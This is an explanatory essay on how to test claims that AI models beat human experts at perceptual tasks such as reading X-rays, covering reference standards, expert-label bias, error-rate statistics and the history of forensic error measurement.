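# Testing the claim that an AI outperforms human experts at a perceptual judgment task

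## Why the claim is hard to test when experts supply the answers

Fingerprint examiners, radiologists and pathologists all do perceptual judgment tasks, in which an expert looks at or listens to something and assigns it to a category, such as "same source" or "cancer". Machine-learning models now do many of these tasks too, and the people who build or study the models often report that they match or outperform the specialists. These reports are hard to check, mainly because the specialists the model has to beat usually also decide what the right answers are. Many of the direct comparisons between experts and AI come from medical imaging. Forensic science, the examination of fingerprints, bullets and other traces for the courts, provides an unusually well-documented case of experts measuring their own errors, because outside reviewers pressed them to do it.

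The claim that a model reads a certain kind of image better than specialists means that it makes fewer errors on those images than they do. To test this, a researcher needs a correct answer for each image and the error rates of both the model and the specialists, measured against those same answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) object in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that researchers usually estimate only the model's performance, and that nobody can call a model superhuman without a proper estimate of how well the humans do.

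Getting the correct answers is the hard part of testing the claim. *Ground truth* is the correct answer for an item, whether or not anyone knows it, such as whether two bullets came from the same gun. A *reference standard* is what a study uses in place of ground truth to score answers, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or a panel's vote. An *expert consensus* is a reference standard based on experts' own answers, combined by vote or discussion. Writers on AI often call all of these "ground truth". Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to write "reference standard" instead, because in medicine the label treated as ground truth may itself be uncertain.

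### One group of experts, three roles

Experts can enter a study as the model's competitors, as the source of the labels, or as the judges of disputed answers, and these roles easily overlap. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation...*, ran 50 sets of dog and cat X-rays through a commercial program called SignalRAY and had 11 board-certified veterinary radiologists report on about 25 sets each. They concluded that the software matched the best radiologist in accuracy (90.2% against 91.0%). For each finding, they took the majority view of everyone who had read the images, including the software, as the correct answer, and did not check it against surgery or laboratory findings. The radiologists were therefore both the competition and the source of the labels, and the software's own answer counted for roughly one vote in six on whether it was right.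 Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in a commentary under the same title, called this circular.

Even when experts serve only as competitors, the test may not measure them fairly. The 11 radiologists answered an advertisement, so they may not be typical. They saw a short case history, which the software did not. Their ordinary free-text reports had to be translated into the program's codes, and according to the funding statement, the vendor's support for the study included that translation. Anything a radiologist left out counted as "normal". Joslyn and colleagues point out that radiologists routinely skip harmless abnormalities, so a sensible omission could be scored as a missed finding.

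Experts who supply the labels pass on both their mistakes and their habits. In the sleep-clinic data behind *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a single expert marked the arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in each patient's recording, so the marks reflect that expert's style. A second specialist scored against those marks is penalized for every difference in style, while a model trained on them may have learned that style. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating clinical AI, describes a more worrying case, in which a model can look accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias. The choice of experts can also change the result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) found that help from an AI produced a significant gain under one set of expert labels and none under another.

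When the model and the expert label disagree, the label may be wrong, so it seems fair to have someone check it again. In *NewsBench* (2026), which concerns news text rather than images, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked as true and an AI judge had flagged as false. For 60% of these claims, they found that the AI had been right or that the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way.

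But reviewing only the disputed items biases the result toward the model. Every disputed item already counts against the model, so a correction can only raise its score, and errors that the model shares with the label are never reviewed. It also matters who does the reviewing. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians agreed on a reference diagnosis for each picture and then decided whether the AI's wrong answers were at least plausible, so they were judging disagreements with their own diagnoses. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* used a more careful design. Two senior radiologists set the reference standard for the CT scans without seeing the AI's output, then reviewed the scans with that output only for exploratory error analysis.

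### Agreement is not accuracy

Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong, so their shared answer may not be close to the truth. PCAST, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, distinguished agreement from accuracy in its 2016 report on forensic science. *Repeatability* is how often an examiner gives the same answer when shown the same item again. *Reproducibility* is how often different examiners give the same answer to the same item. *Accuracy* is how often the answers are correct, and PCAST says it should be measured separately for samples that share a source and samples that do not. Statisticians use "reliability" to mean consistency alone, while PCAST uses it for all three properties together.

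Two examiners who call every pair of fingerprints a match agree perfectly, even though they are wrong about every pair that came from different people. Real experts are never that bad, but those with the same training can share a blind spot that their agreement would not reveal.

Disagreement between experts is more informative than agreement, because when two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six dermatopathologists judged 73 skin samples as either squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer, or a common wart. All six agreed on only 43. They split three against three on five samples, and at least one dissented on each of the other 25. Each even split contains three wrong answers whichever diagnosis is right, and each of the 25 contains at least one, so at least 40 of the 438 answers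 were wrong. The specialists' average error rate was therefore at least 9%, a figure that doesn't depend on knowing the correct diagnoses. An upper limit can't be calculated from these answers, because all six may have been wrong together on some of the 43.

For this reason, a study that uses a panel should report how often its members disagreed before they settled on an answer, as Tejani and colleagues ask. Some studies don't. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, a comparison of ChatGPT-5 with dental specialists, three radiologists read every X-ray separately and then resolved their differences by discussion or a two-to-one vote. The paper describes reliability testing as "not applicable" because the standard was a consensus. This seems backwards, since the three separate readings were the data needed to test reliability.

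### Reading error rates off a 2×2 table

If we assume for now that the reference standard is right, every answer falls into one of four categories. The table below shows SignalRAY's results in the veterinary study, scaled to 1,000 findings, 160 of which the vote labeled abnormal.

| | Software: abnormal | Software: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote: abnormal** | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| **Vote: normal** | 47 | 793 | 840 |

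The *false positive rate* is the share of truly negative items that the reader calls positive, here 47 out of 840, or 5.6%. The *false negative rate* is the share of truly positive items that the reader calls negative, here 50 out of 160, or 31%. Medical papers usually report the complements, specificity (94.4% here) and sensitivity (68.8%). Both rates divide by row totals. Dividing by the first column's total instead gives the share of the software's "abnormal" calls that are false alarms, 47 out of 157, or about 30%. People often confuse the 5.6% with the 30%.

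Accuracy combines missed findings and false alarms into one score. The software got 903 of 1,000 cases right, and the least accurate radiologist in the study got 822. But that radiologist missed only 8 of the 160 abnormal findings, while the software missed 50. The radiologist's lower score came from raising 170 false alarms, compared with the software's 47. A program that answered "normal" every time would have scored 84%, which is also higher than this radiologist's accuracy.

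The ranking also depends on how common abnormal findings are. If both readers kept the same error rates but half of all findings were abnormal, the radiologist would score 87% and the software 82%. The software would score higher only if fewer than about 36% of findings were abnormal.

*Pilot study* (Ma, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite imbalance. It tested six commercial veterinary AI services on abdominal X-rays of 53 dogs with confirmed diagnoses, and 51 of the dogs had disease. The services' average accuracy ranged from 70% to 90%, though answering "diseased" every time would have scored 96%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only 60–65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

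Most perceptual judgments involve a threshold, the amount of evidence at which the reader says "abnormal" or "match". Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A cautious radiologist and a strict program may be equally good at telling normal from abnormal scans and differ only in their thresholds. To show that a model is better and not just stricter, a study has to report both error rates for the model and the experts. If the model has a lower rate of one error and a higher rate of the other, whether it is better depends on which error does more harm. In a criminal case, a false match can help convict an innocent person, which is why PCAST puts special weight on the false positive rate. In cancer screening, misses may matter more.

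### How much an observed rate can tell

An observed error rate is an estimate from a limited number of items. An examiner who makes 5 errors in 100 trials has an observed rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11%. That interval is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

A perfect score needs the same treatment. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

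(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: zero errors in *n* independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. PCAST's exact limits are 3.0% for zero errors in 100 tests and about 1 in 9 for zero errors in 25. With ten tests the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%, so the rule is a little rough for very small samples. The study by Ma and colleagues had two healthy dogs, so a service that raised no false alarm on either could still have a false positive rate as high as 78%.

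Measuring rare errors takes very large tests. PCAST interprets the FBI's studies of fingerprint examiners as suggesting error rates of around one in several hundred. To show with 95% confidence that a model's false positive rate is below 1 in 300, a tester would need about 900 pairs of prints from different people, with no false matches. With one false match, the tester would need about 1,400 pairs.

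The upper limit on the error rate depends on how many independent trials there were. Joslyn and colleagues criticize the veterinary study for treating more than 16,000 graded findings as separate trials, although they came from 50 sets of X-rays that several radiologists had read. Zero errors in 16,000 independent trials would put the limit near 0.02%, while zero errors in 50 would put it at 6%. The proper limit for such data lies between the two and depends on how strongly findings in the same animal, and answers from the same reader, are correlated.

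### Where an independent answer exists, and where it does not

Larger samples do not fix a faulty reference standard, and how good a standard can be depends on the task. Some tasks have an answer that can be established without the experts being tested. A tester who collects a fingerprint from a known person knows whose it is, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up will usually show whether a tumour is malignant. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of growths on the surface of the eye, makes good use of laboratory results. Three specialists gave their consensus without knowing the laboratory result, and the researchers treated agreement with the laboratory and agreement with the specialists as separate outcomes.

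Standards vary in how independent they are of expert judgment, though. A biopsy result is another expert's reading of another image. In four of the 73 skin samples above, most of the six dermatopathologists saw a wart, although the original label was cancer. For endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, *The problem with the ‘truth’* argues that surgery and tissue examination have such well-known limitations that the choice of standard is still open. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that every ground truth, even a direct measurement, is a human construction because somebody chose the instrument and the categories. That is true, but some standards still provide a more independent check than others. A follow-up scan can provide evidence that a radiologist was wrong, which the radiologist's own vote cannot do.

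Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a five-step scale defined partly by small bony growths and the narrowing of the joint, so the grade is a convention for describing what trained readers see. Baltay and colleagues assembled a panel that regraded 50 knees and put 23 of them in the one grade that counts as neither healthy nor diseased.

For some tasks, the only available answers are people's opinions. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had tagged with emotions. Five people each gave one comment a different answer, but two of the answers included "approval", so that became the official label. A language model trained on these consensus labels predicted them better than 87% of the human taggers did. Kucharski contrasts this with the livestock fair where Francis Galton found that farmers' guesses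 at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds. Anyone could check that guess on a scale, and the ox weighed 1,198. The emotion in a Reddit comment has no such independent measure, so the model's result shows that it had learned the researchers' rule for combining opinions. It is hard to say what an "error" would be beyond a departure from that rule.

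## What agreement with expert labels can and cannot show

In many studies each item has a correct answer, but the researcher has only expert labels to score with. How well the scores measure accuracy depends on the kind of mistakes the experts make. If each expert's mistakes are independent of the others', like lapses of attention, simple arithmetic can predict how much they distort the scores. Mistakes that all the experts share cannot be detected from the labels, and a model trained on those labels will probably learn them.

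### Scores when experts err independently

Suppose every scan either shows a disease or doesn't, each expert is right on 90% of scans, and experts make their mistakes independently of one another. The table shows what different readers would score.

| Reader | True accuracy | Score against one expert's labels | Score against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 90% | 97.2% |
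| Expert who supplied no labels | 90% | 82% | 87.8% |
| Member of the panel | 90% | – | 91% |

Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time on a task with two categories, and their errors are independent. A perfect model graded against the first expert's labels scores 90%, because it is marked wrong whenever that expert is wrong. The second expert, graded against the same labels, scores 82%, because the two experts agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), since two wrong answers must match when there are only two categories. The second expert's error rate therefore appears to be 18% when it is actually 10%.

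If three experts answer a yes-or-no question about each scan, and each is independently right 90% of the time, all three are right on 72.9% of scans and exactly two are right on 24.3%. Their majority is therefore right on 97.2% of scans, which is how often a perfect model would agree with it. An equally accurate outside expert agrees with the majority when both are right (0.9 × 0.972) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.028), or 87.8% of the time. A panel member agrees with it more often, 91% of the time, because the member's own vote counts toward the majority. The member disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues vote the other way, which happens on 9% of scans (8.1% where the colleagues are right and 0.9% where the member is).

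The panel member is no better than the outside expert but scores three points higher, at 91%. A model with no vote on the panel would need a true accuracy of about 93.4% to match that score. Scoring specialists against a panel they sat on therefore handicaps the model. The fix is to score each specialist, and the model, only against panels that did not include that specialist.

The first row of the table is a ceiling. Nobody can predict a random slip, so skill at the task can't raise a model's expected score against this expert's labels above 90%. A model that scored 95% would have to be reproducing some of the expert's mistakes. Using the majority label of five experts raises the ceiling to 99.1%, but only if their errors are independent.

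### How a model can beat the expert it learned from

A model trained on an expert's judgments can outperform the expert, as Goldberg (1970) showed in *Man Versus Model of Man*. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had rated, from questionnaire results, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 questionnaire scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

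Goldberg then checked both the psychologists' judgments and the formulas' predictions against the diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was modeled on. The average correlation with the diagnosis (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. The gain was small and both did badly, but the formulas kept their advantage on new patients. Even when Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the formula was more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

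The formula wins because it always gives the same answer to the same scores, whereas a person gets tired or bored and sometimes rates identical profiles differently. It also loses something, because a psychologist may notice meaningful combinations of scores that a linear formula can't represent. Goldberg put the two effects into one equation:

formula's correlation − psychologist's correlation = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

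Here Rₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and C is the correlation between their errors. With Goldberg's average figures, the gain in consistency raised the correlation with the diagnoses by about 0.07, and the loss of insight lowered it by about 0.05.

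If the gain comes from removing random error, it should vanish once that error has been removed. Goldberg's data fit this. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

Neural networks can do the same thing on a larger scale. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, with varying shares of the labels changed to a random wrong digit. The network misread 1.01% of new images when all the training labels were correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. This works because the wrong labels are spread over nine digits. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, a picture of a 3 is labeled "3" 20% of the time and each other digit only about 9% of the time, so "3" is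 still the best answer to learn.

Experts make a lot of random errors in perceptual tasks. In the eye-disease images that Guan and colleagues studied, two experts gave the same grade on a five-step scale only 55.4% of the time. An expert who graded the same image twice gave the same grade only 70.7% of the time. A model could therefore plausibly outperform the specialists who labeled its training data.

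Guan and colleagues add the condition that the teacher's errors must be random. If the labelers had called every badly written 1 a 7, the network would have learned to do the same. Goldberg cites a similar warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that when judges share a misconception about the evidence, a formula built from their judgments will reproduce it.

### Errors that experts share

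Suppose all the radiologists in a study have learned to read a certain harmless shadow as a tumour. The shadow appears on 8% of the scans, and they read the rest correctly. A model that copies them scores 100% against their labels, while a perfect model scores 92%, losing points only on scans where it is right and the experts are wrong. The main difficulty with a model trained on expert labels is that its score rises whether it learns the task or the experts' mistakes.

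Real experts share some errors and make others independently. Suppose each expert is wrong on 10% of scans, as before, but all the experts share eight of every ten mistakes and make the other two independently. Any two experts now agree on 96% of scans, compared with 82% when all their errors were independent. Scored against the majority label of three experts, a fourth expert gets 97.9% and a perfect model gets 91.9%, so the perfect model appears to make about four times as many errors as the expert.

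As the panel grows, the accuracy of its majority label settles at 92%, because every new member makes the same errors on the other 8% of cases. Reviewing disputed answers doesn't catch these errors either. Forensic proficiency tests that score examiners against the participants' consensus have the same weakness.

If two experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from this fact. High agreement is ambiguous. Two experts who agree on 96% of scans may each be 98% accurate with independent errors, or each 90% accurate with mostly shared errors, and we can't tell which from their labels alone.

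### Certifying a superhuman model without the answers

Xu and colleagues tried to compare a model with human annotators without knowing the correct answers. They used an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

The upper limit starts from the fact that two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues then assume that annotators' successes are positively correlated: if one annotator is right on an item, the other is at least as likely as usual to be right. This is plausible, since some items are easier than others. It follows that the chance of both being right is at least the product of their accuracies, and so

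agreement between annotators *i* and *j* ≥ (accuracy of *i*) × (accuracy of *j*)

Averaging over all pairs turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy, so *average accuracy is at most the square root of the mean pairwise agreement*. For the independent 90% experts, who agree on 82% of scans, the limit is √0.82, or 90.6%, only slightly above their actual accuracy.

This calculation has a strict and an approximate form. The strict form includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%, so it gives a higher limit, 93.8% for three of the 90% experts. The approximate form leaves out these self-pairs and gives the 90.6%. This limit is lower, but it can be exceeded if the annotators differ in skill. For example, if one annotator is always right and the other is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items and the approximate limit is 77.5%, but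 their average accuracy is 80%. The two forms converge as the number of annotators grows.

The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its agreement with the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote. This requires a second assumption, that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong answer. The model agrees with the label when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer. Under the assumption, the model alone is right at least as often as both give the same wrong answer, so its agreement with the label cannot be higher than its accuracy.

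The last step accounts for the limited number of test items. Each measured agreement rate could be too high or too low by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance of an error larger than *t* in a given direction is at most exp(−2*Nt*²) for *N* items. Xu and colleagues split the gap between the two limits into an allowance for error in each, add the two bounds on the chance of exceeding those allowances, and subtract the sum from 1 to get their confidence score.

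They first tried the method on two tasks with known answers. In each, 10 online workers looked at 100 computer-generated images of 20 to 40 objects and picked the most common color or the most common shape. The workers averaged 83.6% on color and 54.2% on shape. Both assumptions held, and the stronger of two models exceeded the upper limit once there were more than four annotators for color and more than six for shape.

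But these models had learned from computer-generated examples, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes. The relevant test would use a model trained on the workers' own labels. The weaker model was right on only 57.9% of the shape images that the workers' majority got wrong, so the second assumption can't be taken for granted even in a toy task.

Xu and colleagues applied their method mainly to language tasks. One was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which annotators decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The test set had 10,000 items with five annotators each. The strict upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy was 0.904, and the approximate limit was 0.879. The best model, SemBERT, agreed with the combined label on 0.919 of items. Xu and colleagues report a confidence score above 0.999 for SemBERT, but they computed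 it from the approximate limit. The same formulas give only about 0.7 with the strict limit.

On a two-category sentiment task, the best model also exceeded both limits (0.971 against 0.960 and 0.939), but with only 1,821 test items, its confidence score was 0.62. No model came close on the five-category version.

The confidence score accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It relies on both assumptions being true, and a model that imitates the experts' shared errors violates the second. In the example with the harmless shadow, the combined label is wrong on 8% of scans, and a model that copies the experts is wrong on all of those scans too. It agrees with the label 100% of the time but is 92% accurate, so the "lower limit" is eight percentage points too high.

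Even random guessing satisfies the assumption, which is why Xu and colleagues call it mild. But a model trained on expert labels can do much worse than random guessing on the items that fool the experts.

It can even lead to a false certificate. Suppose that 20 scans in every 100 have a misleading feature that fools each expert 70% of the time, independently, and that everyone reads the other 80 correctly. The experts' average accuracy is 86%. A model trained on many of their labels learns the most common answer, is fooled on all 20, and has an accuracy of 80%. With a panel of five, the method gives these figures:

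| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean agreement between two experts | 91.6% |
| Approximate upper limit for the average expert | 95.7% |
| Strict upper limit for the average expert | 96.6% |
| Model's agreement with the panel's majority | 96.7% |

The model clears both limits, so with enough test items the method would certify it as superhuman, even though it makes 20 errors per 100 scans and the experts make 14. The first assumption holds throughout, and nothing in the labels shows that the second has failed. In the published version, Xu and colleagues note that collusion between annotators could break their assumptions, and they advise collecting some known correct answers to check. Shared training can unintentionally have the same effect.

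Even a sound certificate establishes only that the model is better than the *average* annotator. If three experts are right 96%, 90% and 84% of the time, a model that is right 92% of the time is more accurate than their average but less accurate than the best of them. It is also less accurate than a majority vote, because three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time reach 97.2% by voting.

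In language research, the average annotator is often not an expert. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers had measured the human scores that models were beating on language benchmarks. Annotators for one task qualified with 65% accuracy on practice items, and those for another earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On one benchmark, the humans answered only 3% of the questions that the models had to answer.

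### Estimating error rates from the pattern of answers

A *latent class model* can estimate raters' error rates without correct answers. It treats the true answer for each item as unknown and looks for the error rates that best explain the raters' answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for medical records, where different observers may record different answers for the same patient.

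A simplified case shows how this can work. Suppose there are two categories and three experts, A, B and C, who each make the two kinds of error equally often, independently of one another. Call the difference between how often an expert is right and how often the expert is wrong the expert's *margin*, so that 90% accuracy is a margin of 0.8. Then for any two experts,

(rate of agreement) − (rate of disagreement) = (margin of the first) × (margin of the second)

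If A and B agree on 86% of items, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%, the left-hand sides are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. A's margin is then √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9, so A is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 80% for C. We can therefore calculate all three accuracies from the agreement rates without knowing any of the correct answers, provided we assume that the experts are right more often than wrong. If their accuracies were instead 5%, 10% and 20%, they would agree at the same rates.

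In the usual version, each expert has separate false positive and false negative rates. Three experts giving yes-or-no answers can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the two error rates for each expert and the share of items that are truly positive. With two experts, there are only three independent numbers, which isn't enough to determine the five unknowns.

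Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who has the disease. This works if they apply both tests to two populations with different rates of disease, each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the tests err independently among people with the same disease status. The results then give six independent numbers, enough to estimate the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each test and the rate of disease in each population.

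Dawid and Skene fit their model with the EM algorithm. It starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to the more reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The final estimates can be implausibly extreme. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for such models, notes that this approach often puts probabilities at exactly 0 or 1.

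The more serious problem is the assumption that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests tend to fail together when they work in similar ways, and that all of them may do worse on mild cases of a disease. Both problems apply to experts with the same training who judge the same faint image.

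In the example with mostly shared errors, the experts agree on 96% of scans, so the calculation above puts their accuracy at about 98%, when it is really 90%. If a perfect model were added as another rater, the method would put its accuracy at about 92%. This is because the "true answer" in a latent class model is whatever best explains the agreement among raters, which here is the experts' shared opinion.

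The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* confirm that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but they also show that doing so is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. That ranking doesn't hold for every pattern of error. In the example above, scoring one expert against another gives 96%, which is closer to the real 90% than the latent class estimate is.

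Assuming that errors are independent is sometimes reasonable. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods. With more than three tests, researchers can partly check for correlated errors by adding correlation terms to the model and seeing whether it fits better. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, evaluated models that include such terms for pairs of tests, even when researchers don't know in advance which pairs are related. These models can handle errors that some raters share, but no added term can detect an error that every rater makes every time, because it looks the same as a correct unanimous answer.

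### Scores that allow for disagreement

Another option is to keep the expert labels but interpret the score differently. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues compare a model's predictions with the individual experts' answers and account for how much the experts disagree. In its simplest form, such a ratio divides the model's average disagreement with the experts by the experts' average disagreement with one another. A value below 1 means that the model disagrees with the experts less, on average, than they disagree with one another.

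If experts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a perfect model disagrees with an expert 10% of the time and two experts disagree 18% of the time, a ratio of 0.56. This ratio is fairer than plain accuracy, which would give the perfect model 90% without showing that 90% is the best possible score. Daks and colleagues conclude from their measure that their models for two medical imaging tasks outperformed even the best human experts in the data.

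That conclusion depends on the experts' errors being mostly independent. In the case with mostly shared errors, two experts disagree only 3.9% of the time. A model that makes only the shared mistakes has a ratio of about 0.5, while a perfect model has a ratio of about 2.6. The ratio measures how close a model is to the center of expert opinion, which is the same as accuracy only if that center is correct.

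Uncertain labels can also inflate the model's score. Stutz et al. (2023) studied skin conditions, where each dermatologist lists possible diagnoses and the usual evaluation reduces all the lists to one label. They found that ignoring the uncertainty in those lists makes estimates of a model's performance too optimistic.

In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the score an expert should expect when experts disagree. If 60% of experts choose the majority answer on a certain kind of item, another expert from the same group should match that answer about 60% of the time, which is the *expected accuracy*. On 100 such items, the expert's chance of scoring 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000. Someone who flips a coin should score 50%, so these items do little to distinguish experts from people who are guessing. A study that uses many of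 them may report that a model has matched the experts when the test could hardly have detected a difference.

One study compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labeled, so no competitor was scored against their own vote. The researchers grouped the X-rays by how the five had voted and measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. The AI models included Gemini 3 and GPT 5.1, which newer models have since replaced.

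| Finding and vote | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices, 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Support devices, 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Enlarged heart, all votes | 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Enlarged heart, 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model matched the experts only on X-rays with uncertain labels and did much worse than they did on those with clear labels. For enlarged hearts, the overall scores suggest a tie, while the scores on the unanimous X-rays suggest a large gap. But only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays (about 4%) were positive, so the 0.35 is a weak basis for any conclusion.

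Elangovan and colleagues recommend that researchers report results separately by level of expert agreement, especially when overall scores are below 80%. This is good advice, but one problem with how they apply it is that the vote share from a small panel overstates the accuracy to expect from an expert outside the panel. If three independent experts are each right 90% of the time, the average vote share for the majority answer is 91%. A panel member would agree with the majority that often, but a new expert would agree only 87.8% of the time. In Elangovan and colleagues' own data, outside radiologists averaged 95% accuracy on the X-rays where the panel was unanimous, compared with the 100% predicted by the vote share.

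The panel-member advantage is much larger in their second dataset, about 200,000 breast-screening examinations from Germany. No separate reader was available, so they used a randomly chosen label from the original readers as the human answer. Where those readers had agreed, the "human" scored 100% and the AI 58%. The 100% was guaranteed, because the human answer and the reference answer were the same label.

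Sorting X-rays by agreement also favors the experts, because the unanimous X-rays are the ones radiologists find easy, and different ones may be easy for a model. A model that reads faint signs better than radiologists would show its advantage mostly on the X-rays that divided them, where the labels are too unreliable to measure it. And if all five radiologists mistake the same shadow for a tumour, that X-ray goes into the unanimous group, where its wrong label is treated as one of the most certain.

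## How forensic science came under pressure to measure its errors

For most of the twentieth century, fingerprint and firearms examiners testified in American courts although nobody had systematically measured how often they were wrong. Since the 1990s, judges and outside scientists have pressed for these error rates to be measured. Many examiners and prosecutors have replied that training, experience and professional standards are enough.

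### What examiners do and what courts accepted

A pattern examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a sample of known origin. A fingerprint examiner compares a *latent print*, the often smudged and partial mark that a finger leaves on a surface, with a clean print taken from a suspect. A firearms examiner uses a comparison microscope to examine the marks that a barrel or firing pin left on two bullets or cartridge cases. Each examiner reports an identification (same source), an exclusion (different sources) or an inconclusive result.

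Some features only narrow the source of a mark to a group, as when a shoeprint shows a size 12 of a certain running shoe. It is harder to establish that the mark came from one particular shoe, finger or gun, and no fixed number of matching details is enough to do so. According to the Department of Justice, examiners declare an identification when, based on their training and experience, they would not expect to find the same combination of features in another source.

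For a long time, courts were satisfied by that training and experience and by the belief that every finger and every gun leaves unique marks. Some also accepted remarkable claims about error. In *United States v. Havvard* (2000), the government argued that the fingerprint method had an error rate of zero because any mistake was the examiner's, not the method's. The judge called the claim breathtaking but admitted the evidence. When a method consists of an examiner's judgment, however, its error rate is the examiner's. Under the government's definition, the rate would stay at zero no matter how many mistakes examiners made.

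### Daubert and the Mayfield case

By then the Supreme Court had given judges a reason to ask about error. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. It suggested they consider whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience.

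Neither ruling required a measured error rate, and judges mostly kept admitting pattern evidence. In January 2002, Judge Louis Pollak in Philadelphia ruled that fingerprint examiners could not tell a jury that two prints matched, but he reversed himself two months later.

Then, in 2004, the FBI made a public mistake with a fingerprint. In March, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database for similar prints, and the candidates included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. One FBI examiner identified the print as Mayfield's, and two more confirmed it, knowing the first result. Spanish police reported in April that the print did not match, but the FBI stood by its answer and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police then matched the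 print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologized.

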